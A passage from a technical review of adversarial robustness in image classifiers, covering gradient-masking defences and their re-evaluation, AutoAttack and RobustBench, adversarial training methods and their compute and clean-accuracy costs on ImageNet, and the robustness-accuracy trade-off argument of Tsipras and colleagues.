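Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defence can hide useful gradients, and an attack for each. Some defences include a step that has no usable derivative, such as a filter that cleans the image. The attacker runs the filter as normal but replaces it with a smooth approximation during backpropagation. Other defences transform the image at random, so a single gradient describes only one of many versions. The attacker averages the gradients over many random draws. Some defences pass the image through a long loop of computation in which gradients vanish or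 explode. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables to avoid differentiating through the loop.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. Both ImageNet defences fell to 0% accuracy, one of them at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two defences that did not rely on hidden gradients, which is reassuring for a comparison of adversarially trained models but not a guarantee. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a finding that TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, hides gradients under certain choices of batch size, learning rate and loss weighting.

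### Adversarial logit pairing

The best-known case on ImageNet is a defence that combined adversarial training with an extra penalty. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained networks on clean and attacked images and penalised any difference between the logits of a photograph and those of its attacked copy:

total loss = classification loss + λ × (distance between the two sets of logits),

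where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The idea was to teach the network that the two images show the same thing, which the class label alone does not convey.

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* reports that an Inception v3 network trained with its logit-pairing penalty classified 27.9% of images correctly under targeted attacks with a budget of ε = 16/255. Adversarial training without the penalty gave 3.9%, and standard training 0.7%. The attacks were short for such a large budget. They took at most 10 steps of at most 2/255 each, which can move a colour value by no more than 1.25ε in total.

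Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye attacked the models that Kannan and colleagues had made public (*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, 2018). The accompanying code ran 20 steps of PGD by default, and raising this to 100 was enough to lower accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the models predicted the attacker's chosen wrong class on 98.6% of the images. An untargeted attack lowered accuracy to 0.1%. A standard network did about equally badly at this budget.

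Plots of the loss helped explain the difference. Around some images, the penalty had made the loss surface lower and bumpier, so each gradient step achieved less. The attack needed more steps but still succeeded. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) states the same conclusion in its title.

The 27.9% and 0.6% figures come from different networks, so it would be wrong to say that a better attack cut the first to the second. Kannan and colleagues told the re-evaluators that the 27.9% came from other, unreleased models. The public models used a different design, a residual network. They still had practically no robustness at 16/255, and a short attack had made them look more robust than they were.

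### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Many of these errors came from evaluators choosing poor settings for their attacks. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove the choice. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that survived the previous ones:

1. **APGD-CE** is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with a step size that halves when progress stalls. After each halving it resumes from the best image found so far. This finds failures that PGD misses because its fixed step is too long or too short.
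2. **Targeted APGD-DLR** uses the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. It aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. Because the loss is a ratio, multiplying all logits by a constant has no effect on it, so this attack still works on overconfident models.
3. **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, whereas PGD looks for the highest loss within the budget. It uses the gradients of the logits and can succeed on some models that mask the gradient of the loss.
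4. **Square Attack** changes the image at random and keeps the changes that help, with up to 5,000 queries to the model. It needs no gradients at all, so masking cannot mislead it.

In its basic untargeted form, the loss in the second attack is, for a correctly classified image,

DLR = −(*z*_y − *z*₍₂₎) / (*z*_y − *z*₍₃₎),

where *z*₍₂₎ and *z*₍₃₎ are the second and third highest logits. It lies between −1 and 0 and reaches 0 when the runner-up draws level with the correct class.

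Changing the loss matters more than automating the step size. Across 43 networks, the most effective fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.84%. The automatic step size lowered this to 54.00%, and switching to the DLR loss lowered it to 48.53%.

All four attacks in AutoAttack are useful because three of them sometimes fail badly. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 89.48% under APGD-CE and zero under targeted APGD-DLR. At worst, APGD-CE left accuracy 89 points higher than the best attack on the same network did. The largest gap was 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and less than 12 for targeted APGD-DLR. For 48 of 49 networks without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the networks' developers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 of them and 30 points for eight.

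In a small demonstration on Croce and colleagues' project page for RobustBench, a robust CIFAR-10 model classified 46 of 50 images correctly without an attack and 29 under plain PGD. APGD-CE fooled the model on 19 of the 46, leaving 27, and APGD-DLR fooled it on one of those. The final score was 26 out of 50, or 52%, compared with 58% under PGD.

RobustBench has made AutoAttack the common robustness test for image classifiers. Its maintainers run the attack themselves on each submitted model and require a public paper describing the method. They exclude models whose gradients are generally zero, models with random components and models that run an optimisation loop for each image, because no standard attack measures their robustness reliably. If someone finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the leaderboard also shows the lower score.

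AutoAttack can itself overestimate robustness. Croce and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 model with a reported accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%, and repeating Square Attack from 30 random starts reduced it to 7.40%. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, had beaten the gradient attacks by more than 10 points, a sign that AutoAttack's estimate might be too high. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever this difference exceeds 0.2 points.

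The leaderboard listed six ImageNet models for L∞ attacks when Croce and colleagues described it, and Bunzel counted 30 in 2026. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the leaderboard's standard tool.

### The gap on ImageNet

There are fewer direct comparisons on ImageNet. Croce and Hein tested two versions of ResNet-50 that Logan Engstrom and others released in 2019, one trained against L∞ attacks and one against L2 attacks.

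| Accuracy | L∞ version, ε = 4/255 | L2 version, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.4% | 55.3% |
| Robust, as reported by the developers | 33.38% | 35.09% |
| Under APGD-CE | 31.0% | 31.5% |
| Under targeted APGD-DLR | 27.7% | 28.3% |
| Under targeted FAB | 28.4% | 28.5% |
| Under Square Attack | 46.8% | 46.6% |
| Under AutoAttack | 27.6% | 28.3% |

The reported scores were about six to seven points too high, so roughly one in six of the images counted as robust for the L∞ version was not. Part of this difference may be chance, because Croce and Hein used only 1,000 images. The drop from APGD-CE to AutoAttack, a little over three points in each column, is more reliable because both were measured on the same images. Almost all of that drop comes from the DLR loss. Square Attack is much weaker than the gradient attacks here, as expected for models with useful gradients.

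These errors are much smaller than those of the broken defences. A similar error is a reasonable guess for other ImageNet models with ordinary adversarial training, but two versions of one network are too few to show how much the error varies. Both tests also used budgets other than 8/255.

### Checking an evaluation

An evaluator who has only PGD scores can still look for signs of failure, using checks similar to those recommended by Carlini and colleagues and Athalye and colleagues. One check is to double the number of steps, which the public logit pairing models would have failed immediately. Another is to compare PGD with FGSM, which takes only one step. PGD should do more damage, and if FGSM does more, PGD has probably become stuck.

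A larger budget should never raise accuracy, and a very large one should reduce it to almost zero. At 128/255, an attack can turn every photograph into the same grey image. A deterministic model must then give every photograph the same label, which is correct for only one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so an attack that leaves more than 0.1% accuracy at that budget is faulty.

PGD should also beat attacks that know less. Trying 100,000 random points in the box should not reveal adversarial examples that PGD missed, and neither should an attack without gradients. Besides Square Attack, evaluators use methods that estimate the gradient from the model's answers. The appendix to the benchmark by Dong and colleagues gives the formula for two of them, NES and SPSA:

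*ĝ* = (1/*q*) Σᵢ [*J*(*x* + σ*u*ᵢ) − *J*(*x* − σ*u*ᵢ)] / (2σ) × *u*ᵢ.

The attacker shifts the image a short distance σ in a random direction *u*ᵢ and, separately, in the opposite direction, then records the difference in the loss *J* between the two shifted images. Averaging over *q* directions gives a rough estimate of the gradient. Dong and colleagues used 100 directions, so each estimate took 200 queries. This method can work where backpropagation returns a zero or misleading gradient.

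Earlier studies disagreed on whether networks with more parameters are easier to fool, and failed attacks could have explained the conflict. Gupta and colleagues tested networks of increasing size with PGD, and checked for such failures by repeating the test with AutoAttack and running a software package that detects known attack failures. The package found none, and the larger networks were more robust.

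Evaluations still go wrong, even when they use AutoAttack, the standard tool. The developers of a defence named Sabre had run it, but *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) broke the defence by correcting one line of Sabre's code. The developers replied that they had left attacks designed specifically against Sabre to future work, and that gradient-free attacks lay outside their threat model.

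*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found the overconfidence problem in models for voting data. Rounding produced zero gradients in two networks, and in a third, APGD did not become steadily more effective as the budget grew. The standard DLR formula needs at least three classes and these models have only two, but a modified version overcame the problem. Diffusion purification, a newer defence, uses an image generator to clean each picture before classification. *Auto-ART* cites evidence that faulty gradients through the generator inflated the defence's scores. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still calls robustness evaluations particularly sensitive to the attack's settings and implementation.

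### Effects on a rank correlation

Equal overestimates leave a rank correlation unchanged, and unequal ones matter only if they are large enough to move one model past another.

Croce and Hein evaluated 25 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. For 16 of them, APGD-CE gave a score between 0.7 and 4.1 points higher than AutoAttack, and the two attacks rank these 16 in the same order except for two pairs of neighbours that swap places. For the other nine, the difference ranged from 8 to 89 points. The network that scored 89.48% under APGD-CE ranks first among the 25 under that attack and last under AutoAttack.

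Croce and Hein's table contains the figures needed to correlate clean accuracy with accuracy under attack, although they did not calculate this themselves. Across all 25 networks, the rank correlation is +45% under APGD-CE and −36% under AutoAttack. The networks, images and budget are the same, so the change of sign is due entirely to the attack.

The sign changes because the large errors were concentrated among accurate networks. Seven of the nine had a clean accuracy above 89%, compared with two of the other 16. This is probably because a defence that only hides the gradients leaves the network close to a standard one, so it keeps most of its clean accuracy. A weak attack then makes accurate networks look robust and pushes the correlation upwards.

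If Ren and colleagues' scores for 63 ImageNet models contained errors of this kind, the true correlation would probably be more negative than −41.8%. If the errors were concentrated among the less accurate models, it would be less negative. Large errors seem less likely in this set than in the CIFAR-10 set, which included many unusual defences, because ordinary adversarial training has held up well under stronger attacks. Small errors could still change the ranking of models whose scores at 8/255 are low and close together.

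## How are models adversarially trained, and how much accuracy does it cost?

Adversarial training produced nearly all the networks that resist PGD well, but it takes several times as much computation as standard training and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs. A ResNet-50 adversarially trained on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 8/255 loses 21 percentage points of accuracy on unperturbed images.

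### The min-max objective

Standard training looks for weights θ that make the average loss over the training images as small as possible. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each image with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

minimise over θ the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ].

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* put this formula at the centre of research on defences. The idea of optimising for the worst case goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s. PGD searches for a solution to the inner maximisation, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. If the bracketed term were close to zero for an image, no perturbation within the budget could fool the network on it, whatever method the attacker used. Many earlier defences targeted particular attacks and offered no such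 guarantee.

An exact solution would require a perfect attack after every small change to the weights. In practice, the developer runs a short attack, treats the attacked image as fixed, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at that image. The worst perturbation depends on the weights, so it isn't obvious that treating the image as fixed gives the right gradient.

Danskin's theorem justifies the shortcut for smooth functions. When the weights change slightly, the worst perturbation usually either stays at the edge of the box or shifts a little around a peak, where the loss is almost flat. Either way, its movement barely affects the loss, so only the direct effect of the weights matters. Real networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, because their loss has kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless found that the loss on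 attacked images fell steadily during training on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### One training step

A family of ImageNet networks that researchers released in 2020 follows a typical recipe. Each training step goes as follows.

1. **Draw a batch.** Take 512 training photographs, crop them at random and flip some of them horizontally.
2. **Attack the batch.** Hold the weights fixed and run PGD against the network in its current state, with three steps of 2ε/3 each.
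3. **Compute the loss.** Run the network on the attacked images and compare its answers with the original labels. The unaltered photographs do not enter the loss.
4. **Update the weights.** Adjust the weights slightly to lower this loss, as in standard training.
5. **Move on.** Discard the attacked images and draw the next batch.

One pass through the 1,281,167 training images, called an epoch, takes about 2,500 of these steps. The recipe has 90 epochs, or about 225,000 updates, so the network trains on each image 90 times, with a new perturbation each time. Perturbations computed in advance would soon be out of date because the network's weights keep changing. Mądry and colleagues point out that the repetition also makes random restarts unnecessary during training, since each image gets a new starting point in every epoch.

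The training attack uses far fewer steps than the 20 to 100 common in tests, but its steps are large enough that together they can cover a distance of 2ε.

The network also needs enough capacity, because separating whole boxes of images takes a more complicated boundary than separating single points. Mądry and colleagues repeatedly doubled the size of a small MNIST network. The smallest versions learned to classify ordinary digits under standard training, but under PGD training they gave the same answer to every image. Larger versions learned to classify both ordinary and attacked digits. On CIFAR-10, the wide network reached 95.2% clean accuracy after standard training and 87.3% after PGD training at 8/255, a drop of about eight points.

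### What training costs in compute

Each attack step takes one forward and backward pass, and the weight update takes one more, so *K*-step adversarial training takes about *K* + 1 times as much computation as standard training. For the three-step recipe above, that is about 460 million image passes instead of 115 million.

Early on, most laboratories lacked the compute to adversarially train ImageNet models, as *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2019) describes. Kurakin and colleagues trained the first such classifiers against one-step attacks, which take little compute, but an iterated attack defeated those classifiers completely. Kannan and colleagues later trained against ten-step attacks on 53 graphics processors. Another group used 30-step attacks and 128 processors, which took 31 times the compute of standard training. The last two projects trained against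 targeted attacks, which are easier to resist than untargeted ones.

#### "Free" training

Shafahi and colleagues noticed that the backward pass that computes the gradient for the weights in standard training can also compute the gradient for the pixels with almost no extra computation. Their "free" method uses these gradients to update the weights and the perturbation after the same pass. Each pass gives only one step of the attack, so the method repeats each batch *m* times in a row and divides the number of epochs by *m* to keep the total number of passes the same as in standard training. The perturbation left over from one batch becomes the starting point for the next.

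Shafahi and colleagues trained the following ResNet-50 networks this way on four processors, in less than 50 hours per run, using 2/255 for both training and testing.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 100-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0% | 0.04% |
| Free, *m* = 2 | 71.2% | 36.3% |
| Free, *m* = 4 | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Free, *m* = 6 | 60.6% | 41.9% |
| Free, *m* = 8 | 58.1% | 40.0% |

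Repeating each batch up to four times makes the network more robust but less accurate on clean images. Further repeats reduce both robustness and clean accuracy. More repeats mean fewer passes through the dataset, which harms a network even without attacks, as Shafahi and colleagues confirmed by repeating batches in standard training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Part of the loss in clean accuracy therefore comes from repeating batches rather than from making the network robust.

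With perturbations limited to 4/255, free training with *m* = 4 gave a ResNet-50 60.2% clean accuracy and 31.8% accuracy under PGD after about 50 hours. Ordinary adversarial training with two-step PGD raised both by about four points, to 64.1% and 36.3%, but took about 174 hours. Using a larger network with free training could make up much of the difference. A ResNet-152 reached 64.4% and 36.0%, but took about 2.4 times as long to train this way as the ResNet-50.

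#### "Fast" training

A year later, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, returned to the one-step attack that researchers had given up on. Their method starts from a random point in the box, takes one FGSM step of 1.25ε, clips the result and trains on it. This needs two backward passes per batch, one for the attack and one for the weights. They combined it with standard training speedups, such as lower numerical precision and a learning rate that rises and then falls.

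The success of FGSM training depends on the starting point and the step size. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, a network trained with FGSM steps of 8/255 from the unaltered image had 85.2% accuracy on clean images and 0% under PGD. Starting from a random point raised accuracy under PGD to 44.0%, and lengthening the step to 10/255 raised it to 46.1%. A step of 16/255 brought it back to 0%.

The failed methods, a full step from the unaltered image and a double step from a random point, both move almost every colour value to the edge of its allowed range, so the network trains only on the corners of the box of allowed images. It learns to resist those but still fails against PGD, which can stop anywhere inside the box. By contrast, a step of 10/255 from a random start leaves about three in eight values short of the edge. Wong and colleagues called the failure catastrophic overfitting and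 thought it might explain why earlier attempts with FGSM had failed.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that the random start raises the largest workable budget on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, but that robust accuracy is again zero at 10/255. A training budget of 8/255 is therefore close to the limit. The paper argues that the random start helps by making the average perturbation smaller, which keeps the loss closer to linear and so makes a single step more accurate.

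On ImageNet, a network trained with the fast method for 12 hours reached 43% accuracy under PGD at 2/255. *Fast FGSM*, a code page for the method, reports that this network had 60.9% accuracy on clean images, while an equally robust network trained with the free method had 64.4% but took 52 hours.

In Wong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, their fast method was less robust than PGD training when both used the same speed-ups, although they describe it as just as effective. Seven-step PGD training took 69 minutes and reached 50.7% accuracy under attack, while the fast method took 12 minutes and reached 46.1%. The fast network was slightly more accurate on clean images. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, Croce and colleagues list a ResNet-50 trained with the fast method at 55.6% clean accuracy and 26.2% under AutoAttack, and a ResNet-50 from the three-step family at 64.0% and 35.0%.

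Better training raises both clean accuracy and robustness. For this reason alone, the two will tend to be positively correlated across a set of adversarially trained models if some were trained with much more compute than others.

Later fast methods extend to larger perturbation budgets. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and reported higher clean and robust accuracy than the free and fast methods. Two of its three variants start each attack from the same image's perturbation from the previous epoch. For ImageNet this would require storing about 193 billion numbers, so the paper used only the variant that doesn't need this storage.

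### How the loss grows with the training budget

The 2020 family of networks shows most clearly how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training, because its developers changed the training budget and kept the rest of the recipe the same. The table shows clean accuracy on ImageNet after training against L∞ attacks. Wide ResNet-50-2 is a version of ResNet-50 with twice the width.

| Training budget | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet-50-2 |
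|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% | 75.8% | 77.0% |
| 0.5/255 | 66.1% | 73.7% | 75.8% |
| 1/255 | 63.5% | 72.1% | 74.7% |
| 2/255 | 59.6% | 69.1% | 72.4% |
| 4/255 | 52.5% | 63.9% | 68.4% |
| 8/255 | 42.1% | 54.5% | 60.8% |

Accuracy falls at every step in every column. For ResNet-50, the total loss is 2.1 points at 0.5/255, 3.8 at 1/255, 6.7 at 2/255, 11.9 at 4/255 and 21.3 at 8/255. Each doubling of the budget multiplies the loss by about 1.8, so within this range no budget is small enough to leave accuracy unchanged, and accuracy does not suddenly collapse.

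Larger networks lose much less accuracy. At 8/255, ResNet-18 loses 27.7 points, ResNet-50 loses 21.3 and the wide network loses 16.2. Adversarial training therefore widens the accuracy gap between the best and worst networks from about seven points to almost 19. This agrees with the capacity experiments on MNIST, where adversarial training hurt the smallest networks most.

Training against L2 attacks gives a similar picture. The table includes Wide ResNet-50-4, which is four times as wide as ResNet-50.

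| L2 training budget | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet-50-2 | Wide ResNet-50-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.79% | 75.80% | 76.97% | 77.91% |
| 1 | 62.32% | 70.43% | 73.41% | 75.51% |
| 3 | 53.12% | 62.83% | 66.90% | 69.67% |
| 5 | 45.59% | 56.13% | 60.94% | 65.20% |

Adversarial training with very small L2 budgets, up to 0.05, causes no measurable loss of accuracy. ResNet-50 stays within about 0.2 points of the standard network, and Wide ResNet-50-2 scores up to 0.3 points higher than its standard version. Differences this small could easily be due to chance in a test on 50,000 images.

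The developers also trained six other designs at an L2 budget of 3. The fairly large DenseNet-161 and ResNeXt-50 each lost about 11 percentage points of accuracy, and VGG-16 lost 17. Three compact networks intended for phones lost between 15 and 21 points. ShuffleNet lost the most, falling from 64.3% to 42.9%. A figure for the accuracy lost to adversarial training therefore means little without the architecture and the budget.

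These tables show two opposite tendencies that bear on the correlation of −41.8%. When one architecture is trained at several budgets, the copies with the largest budgets have the lowest clean accuracy but should normally do best in a test at 8/255, which lowers the correlation. Among different architectures trained at the same budget, the larger ones tend to do better on both measures, which raises it. For example, for networks trained at 4/255, Croce and colleagues measured accuracies under AutoAttack of 25.3% for ResNet-18, 35.0% for ResNet-50 and 38.1% for Wide ResNet-50-2, the same order as their clean accuracy.

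Very few ImageNet results show how much robustness adversarial training adds at 8/255, because most papers test at 2/255 or 4/255. Shafahi and colleagues trained and tested with perturbations of up to 7/255 and found that free training still helped, but that robust networks became harder to train as the perturbations grew. At 4/255, adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy by about 12 points and raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from zero to 35%.

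### Robust models against standard ones

The 2020 networks are a controlled experiment on a few older designs. A wider comparison requires matching each robust model with a suitable standard one. VanillaBench, a July 2026 preprint by Bunzel, does this for 186 robust models from RobustBench, including the 30 for ImageNet at 4/255. It subtracts the standard model's accuracy from the robust model's clean accuracy, so a negative result means the robust model is less accurate.

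The result depends heavily on the reference. For the ImageNet models, Bunzel's tables give these averages:

| Standard reference | Reference accuracy | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|
| Best model of any kind | 91.0% | −17.9 points |
| Best model up to the robust model's year | 91.0% (median) | −17.8 points |
| Median of the ten best models | 89.9% | −16.7 points |
| Median of all listed models | 82.6% | −9.5 points |
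| Same architecture | 83.1% (median) | −8.5 points |

The comparison between models with the same architecture is by far the fairest. The 91.0% accuracy is from CoCa, a 2022 model trained on images paired with text, while 29 of the 30 robust models used no additional training data. The 17.9-point gap therefore also reflects CoCa's design and training data. Matching the architecture removes a little over half of the gap, and the rest is a better estimate of the accuracy lost to adversarial training.

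For individual models, the matched gap ranges from −20.5 to +0.4 points, with a median of −7.7. The 2020 family falls within this range, losing 17.3, 11.9 and 8.6 points at the same budget. Only one ImageNet model beat its standard counterpart, and its 0.4-point lead is too small to mean much because RobustBench typically tests ImageNet models on 5,000 images.

The loss in accuracy also varies between datasets. The mean matched gap at 8/255 is −7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and −17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. But for many of the CIFAR models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact architecture and used a related architecture's instead. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap narrows to −14.0. By his count, all 30 ImageNet comparisons are exact matches.

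Robust and standard models with the same architecture may still have been trained differently. The reference accuracies come from published papers and from torchvision, a software library that includes trained networks. Where torchvision offers both an original and an improved training recipe, Bunzel chose the original. A robust model from 2023 may have had longer training or heavier image augmentation than its standard counterpart, which would make the measured accuracy gap too small. In the 2020 family, the robust and standard models share the same recipe.

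VanillaBench is also a single-author preprint with some slips. Its figure captions give an ImageNet reference accuracy of 93.58% for the ten best standard models, but its tables list only 91.0% for the single best. Bunzel writes that a ConvNeXt by Singh and colleagues comes closest to the median standard model, but the numbers match a different entry, MixedNUTS. The best accuracy stays at 91.0% even after he excludes models with extra training data, so the filter seems to have missed CoCa. None of these slips affects the architecture-matched average, which also agrees with the controlled experiment.

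### What has narrowed the gap

In Bunzel's tables, the mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rises from 62.6% for models published in 2019 to 72.6% for 2022 and 77.4% for 2024. The best standard model improved more slowly, from 87.5% to 91.0%, so its lead over the robust models' mean fell from 25 points to less than 14. Robustness rose as well, as the following selection from the list that Croce and colleagues maintain shows. All scores under attack are for AutoAttack at 4/255.

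| Model | Year | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2019 | 62.6% | 29.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 2020 | 64.0% | 35.0% |
| XCiT-L12 | 2022 | 73.8% | 47.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem | 2023 | 72.7% | 49.5% |
| ConvNeXt-L + ConvStem | 2023 | 77.0% | 57.7% |
| Swin-L | 2023 | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| MixedNUTS | 2024 | 81.5% | 58.5% |

#### Newer architectures

Much of the improvement came with newer network designs. XCiT and Swin are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across them. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that uses several design elements from transformers. In 2023, Naman Singh, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein trained several such networks and replaced the coarse first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a short stack of convolutions called a ConvStem.

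Their smallest ConvNeXt is only slightly larger than ResNet-50, yet it beats the 2020 ResNet-50 by 8.7 points on clean images and 14.5 points under attack. The architecture explains only part of this gain, because the training recipe had also changed. Larger models do better still, with clean accuracy rising by 4.3 points and accuracy under attack by 8.2 from the smallest ConvNeXt to the largest.

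Better architectures also make standard networks more accurate, so higher clean accuracy in robust models does not by itself show that robustness now requires giving up less accuracy. The gap between robust models and the best standard model shrank partly because developers stopped using small, old networks for adversarial training. There is weaker evidence that the accuracy loss has shrunk within a given architecture, though the results for wider networks suggest that size does reduce it.

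#### More data

AdvXL (2024) applied adversarial training to web-scale data. To limit the compute required, its developers first trained vision transformers on reduced versions of the images with weak attacks, then briefly on larger images with stronger attacks. Their largest model had about a billion parameters and was trained on about a billion web images. It reached roughly 84% clean accuracy and 71% under AutoAttack at 4/255, more than 11 points above the robust accuracy of the Swin-L in the table. Its clean accuracy was still about seven points below CoCa's.

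AdvXL shows that a model can score much higher on both accuracy and robustness at once. It does not show how much adversarial training reduced accuracy, because that would require a comparison with a standard model of the same size trained on the same data.

#### Changes after training

MeanSparse, from 2024, modifies a network that has already been adversarially trained. It suppresses small variations of the network's internal values around their averages, on the theory that attackers exploit these variations while ordinary recognition hardly needs them. This barely changes accuracy on clean images, which is 78.8% for a Swin-L with MeanSparse and 78.9% without it.

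The gain in robustness is uncertain. Bunzel gives the modified Swin-L 62.1% under AutoAttack, which would make it the most robust ImageNet model in his comparison. The list by Croce and colleagues gives it 58.9%, slightly below the plain version's 59.6%. The two sources also differ on CIFAR-10, where their figures for the leading MeanSparse model are 75.3% and 73.1%. A stronger attack than AutoAttack may explain the lower scores, which show no benefit from MeanSparse.

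MixedNUTS instead runs a standard ConvNeXt V2 and a robust Swin-L on the same image and mixes their predictions, after a transformation that gives the robust network's prediction more weight when its confidence is high. Neither network needs further training. Compared with the plain Swin-L in the table, the mixture's clean accuracy is 2.6 points higher, at 81.5%, and its accuracy under attack is 1.1 points lower. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, a similar mixture scores 83.1% on clean images and 41.8% under attack, while the best single network on the list scores 75.2% and 42.7%.

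This is the best trade-off in the table, but it requires running two large networks on every image. The clean accuracy also means something different here, because some of the correct answers on ordinary photographs come from a standard network that by itself would score close to zero under attack.

#### The most recent work

Bunzel notes that the newest models on RobustBench date from 2024, so the leaderboard offers no evidence of further progress on ImageNet in 2025 or 2026. Researchers have continued to look for training methods that reduce accuracy less. *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (Yi, Lai and Li, 2026) presents one such method, TART.

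TART assumes that natural images occupy a thin, curved surface within the space of all possible pixel values. A perturbation can move an image along this surface, towards other natural-looking images, or away from it. Yi and colleagues argue that training on perturbations away from the surface distorts the boundaries between classes and reduces clean accuracy. In a CIFAR-10 network, they found that adversarial perturbations made an average angle of 74 degrees with the surface, so they pointed mostly away from it.

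Before training, the method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, to estimate the directions along the surface at every training image. During training, it attacks every image in the batch and measures how far each perturbation extends along those directions. The model then trains on the attacked versions of the half with the largest values and the original versions of the rest. Training takes 1.24 times as long as ordinary adversarial training.

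Yi and colleagues report that clean accuracy rises without a loss of robustness. But half of the images in each batch are unaltered, which could raise clean accuracy no matter how that half is chosen, so the important comparison is with a randomly chosen half. The method would also be hard to use on ImageNet. It stores its estimates for each training image in advance, which rules out random crops and flips. Each direction along the surface also takes two stored numbers per colour value, or nearly 400 billion numbers for the whole ImageNet training set.

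On CIFAR-10, adversarial training now reduces clean accuracy only slightly at 8/255, the full perturbation budget in Ren and colleagues' ImageNet test. The top network on Croce and colleagues' list has 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% under AutoAttack, while the standard network on the same list has 94.8% and 0%. This comparison understates the loss from adversarial training because the robust network is much larger. Even so, there is no comparable result on ImageNet at that budget.

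### When adversarial examples raise accuracy

In one well-known case, training on adversarial examples made an ImageNet classifier more accurate. AdvProp, a method that researchers at Google and Johns Hopkins University introduced in 2019, raised the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a leading convolutional network of the time, from 84.5% to 85.2%. Croce and colleagues also list better generalisation among the uses of research on norm-bounded attacks.

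Unlike ordinary adversarial training, AdvProp trains the network on both a clean and an attacked version of each batch, using the sum of the two losses. It also gives each version its own set of normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal values according to their average and spread. Attacked images produce different averages from clean ones, and a single set of layers would mix the two. The two versions share nearly all the other weights.

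After training, the developers discard the layers for attacked images and classify everything with the layers for clean images. The attacked images serve as data augmentation during training, like random crops and flips, and the aim is higher accuracy on ordinary photographs rather than resistance to PGD. A classifier built to withstand PGD cannot use separate layers for clean and attacked images, because it cannot reliably distinguish them.

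## Why does robustness training lower accuracy?

A ResNet-50 trained against perturbations of up to 8/255 loses 21 points of clean accuracy, and researchers disagree about why. Some think the most accurate way to classify photographs is inherently vulnerable to such perturbations, so no training method can avoid the loss. Others blame a shortage of training images, networks that are too small, or a training objective that rewards wrong answers. The dispute matters for the correlation of −41.8% because the loss should shrink over time only if it comes from today's data and methods.

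### One strong feature and many weak ones

The best-known argument for an inherent trade-off comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They constructed a classification problem simple enough to allow a proof. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier sees one strong feature and *d* weak ones:

- The strong feature *x*₁ equals *y* with probability *p* and −*y* otherwise.
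- Each weak feature equals η*y* plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η is small.

If *p* is 0.95, a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time. A single weak feature is hardly better than a coin toss, but averaging all *d* weak features reduces the noise to 1/√*d*. If η is 3/√*d*, the average lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign gives the right label more than 99% of the time. A developer who cares only about accuracy would therefore rely on the weak features.

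An attacker can exploit this by shifting every weak feature by 2η against the label. The weak features then look exactly like those of the opposite class, and the averaging classifier is wrong more than 99% of the time. With 150,528 weak features, the number of colour values in an ImageNet input, η is about 0.008 and the shift is only about 0.015, whereas changing the sign of the strong feature takes a shift of at least 1.

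The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every possible classifier for this problem. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ and the attacker may change each feature by 2η or more, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ × *p* / (1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.95, the factor *p*/(1 − *p*) is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

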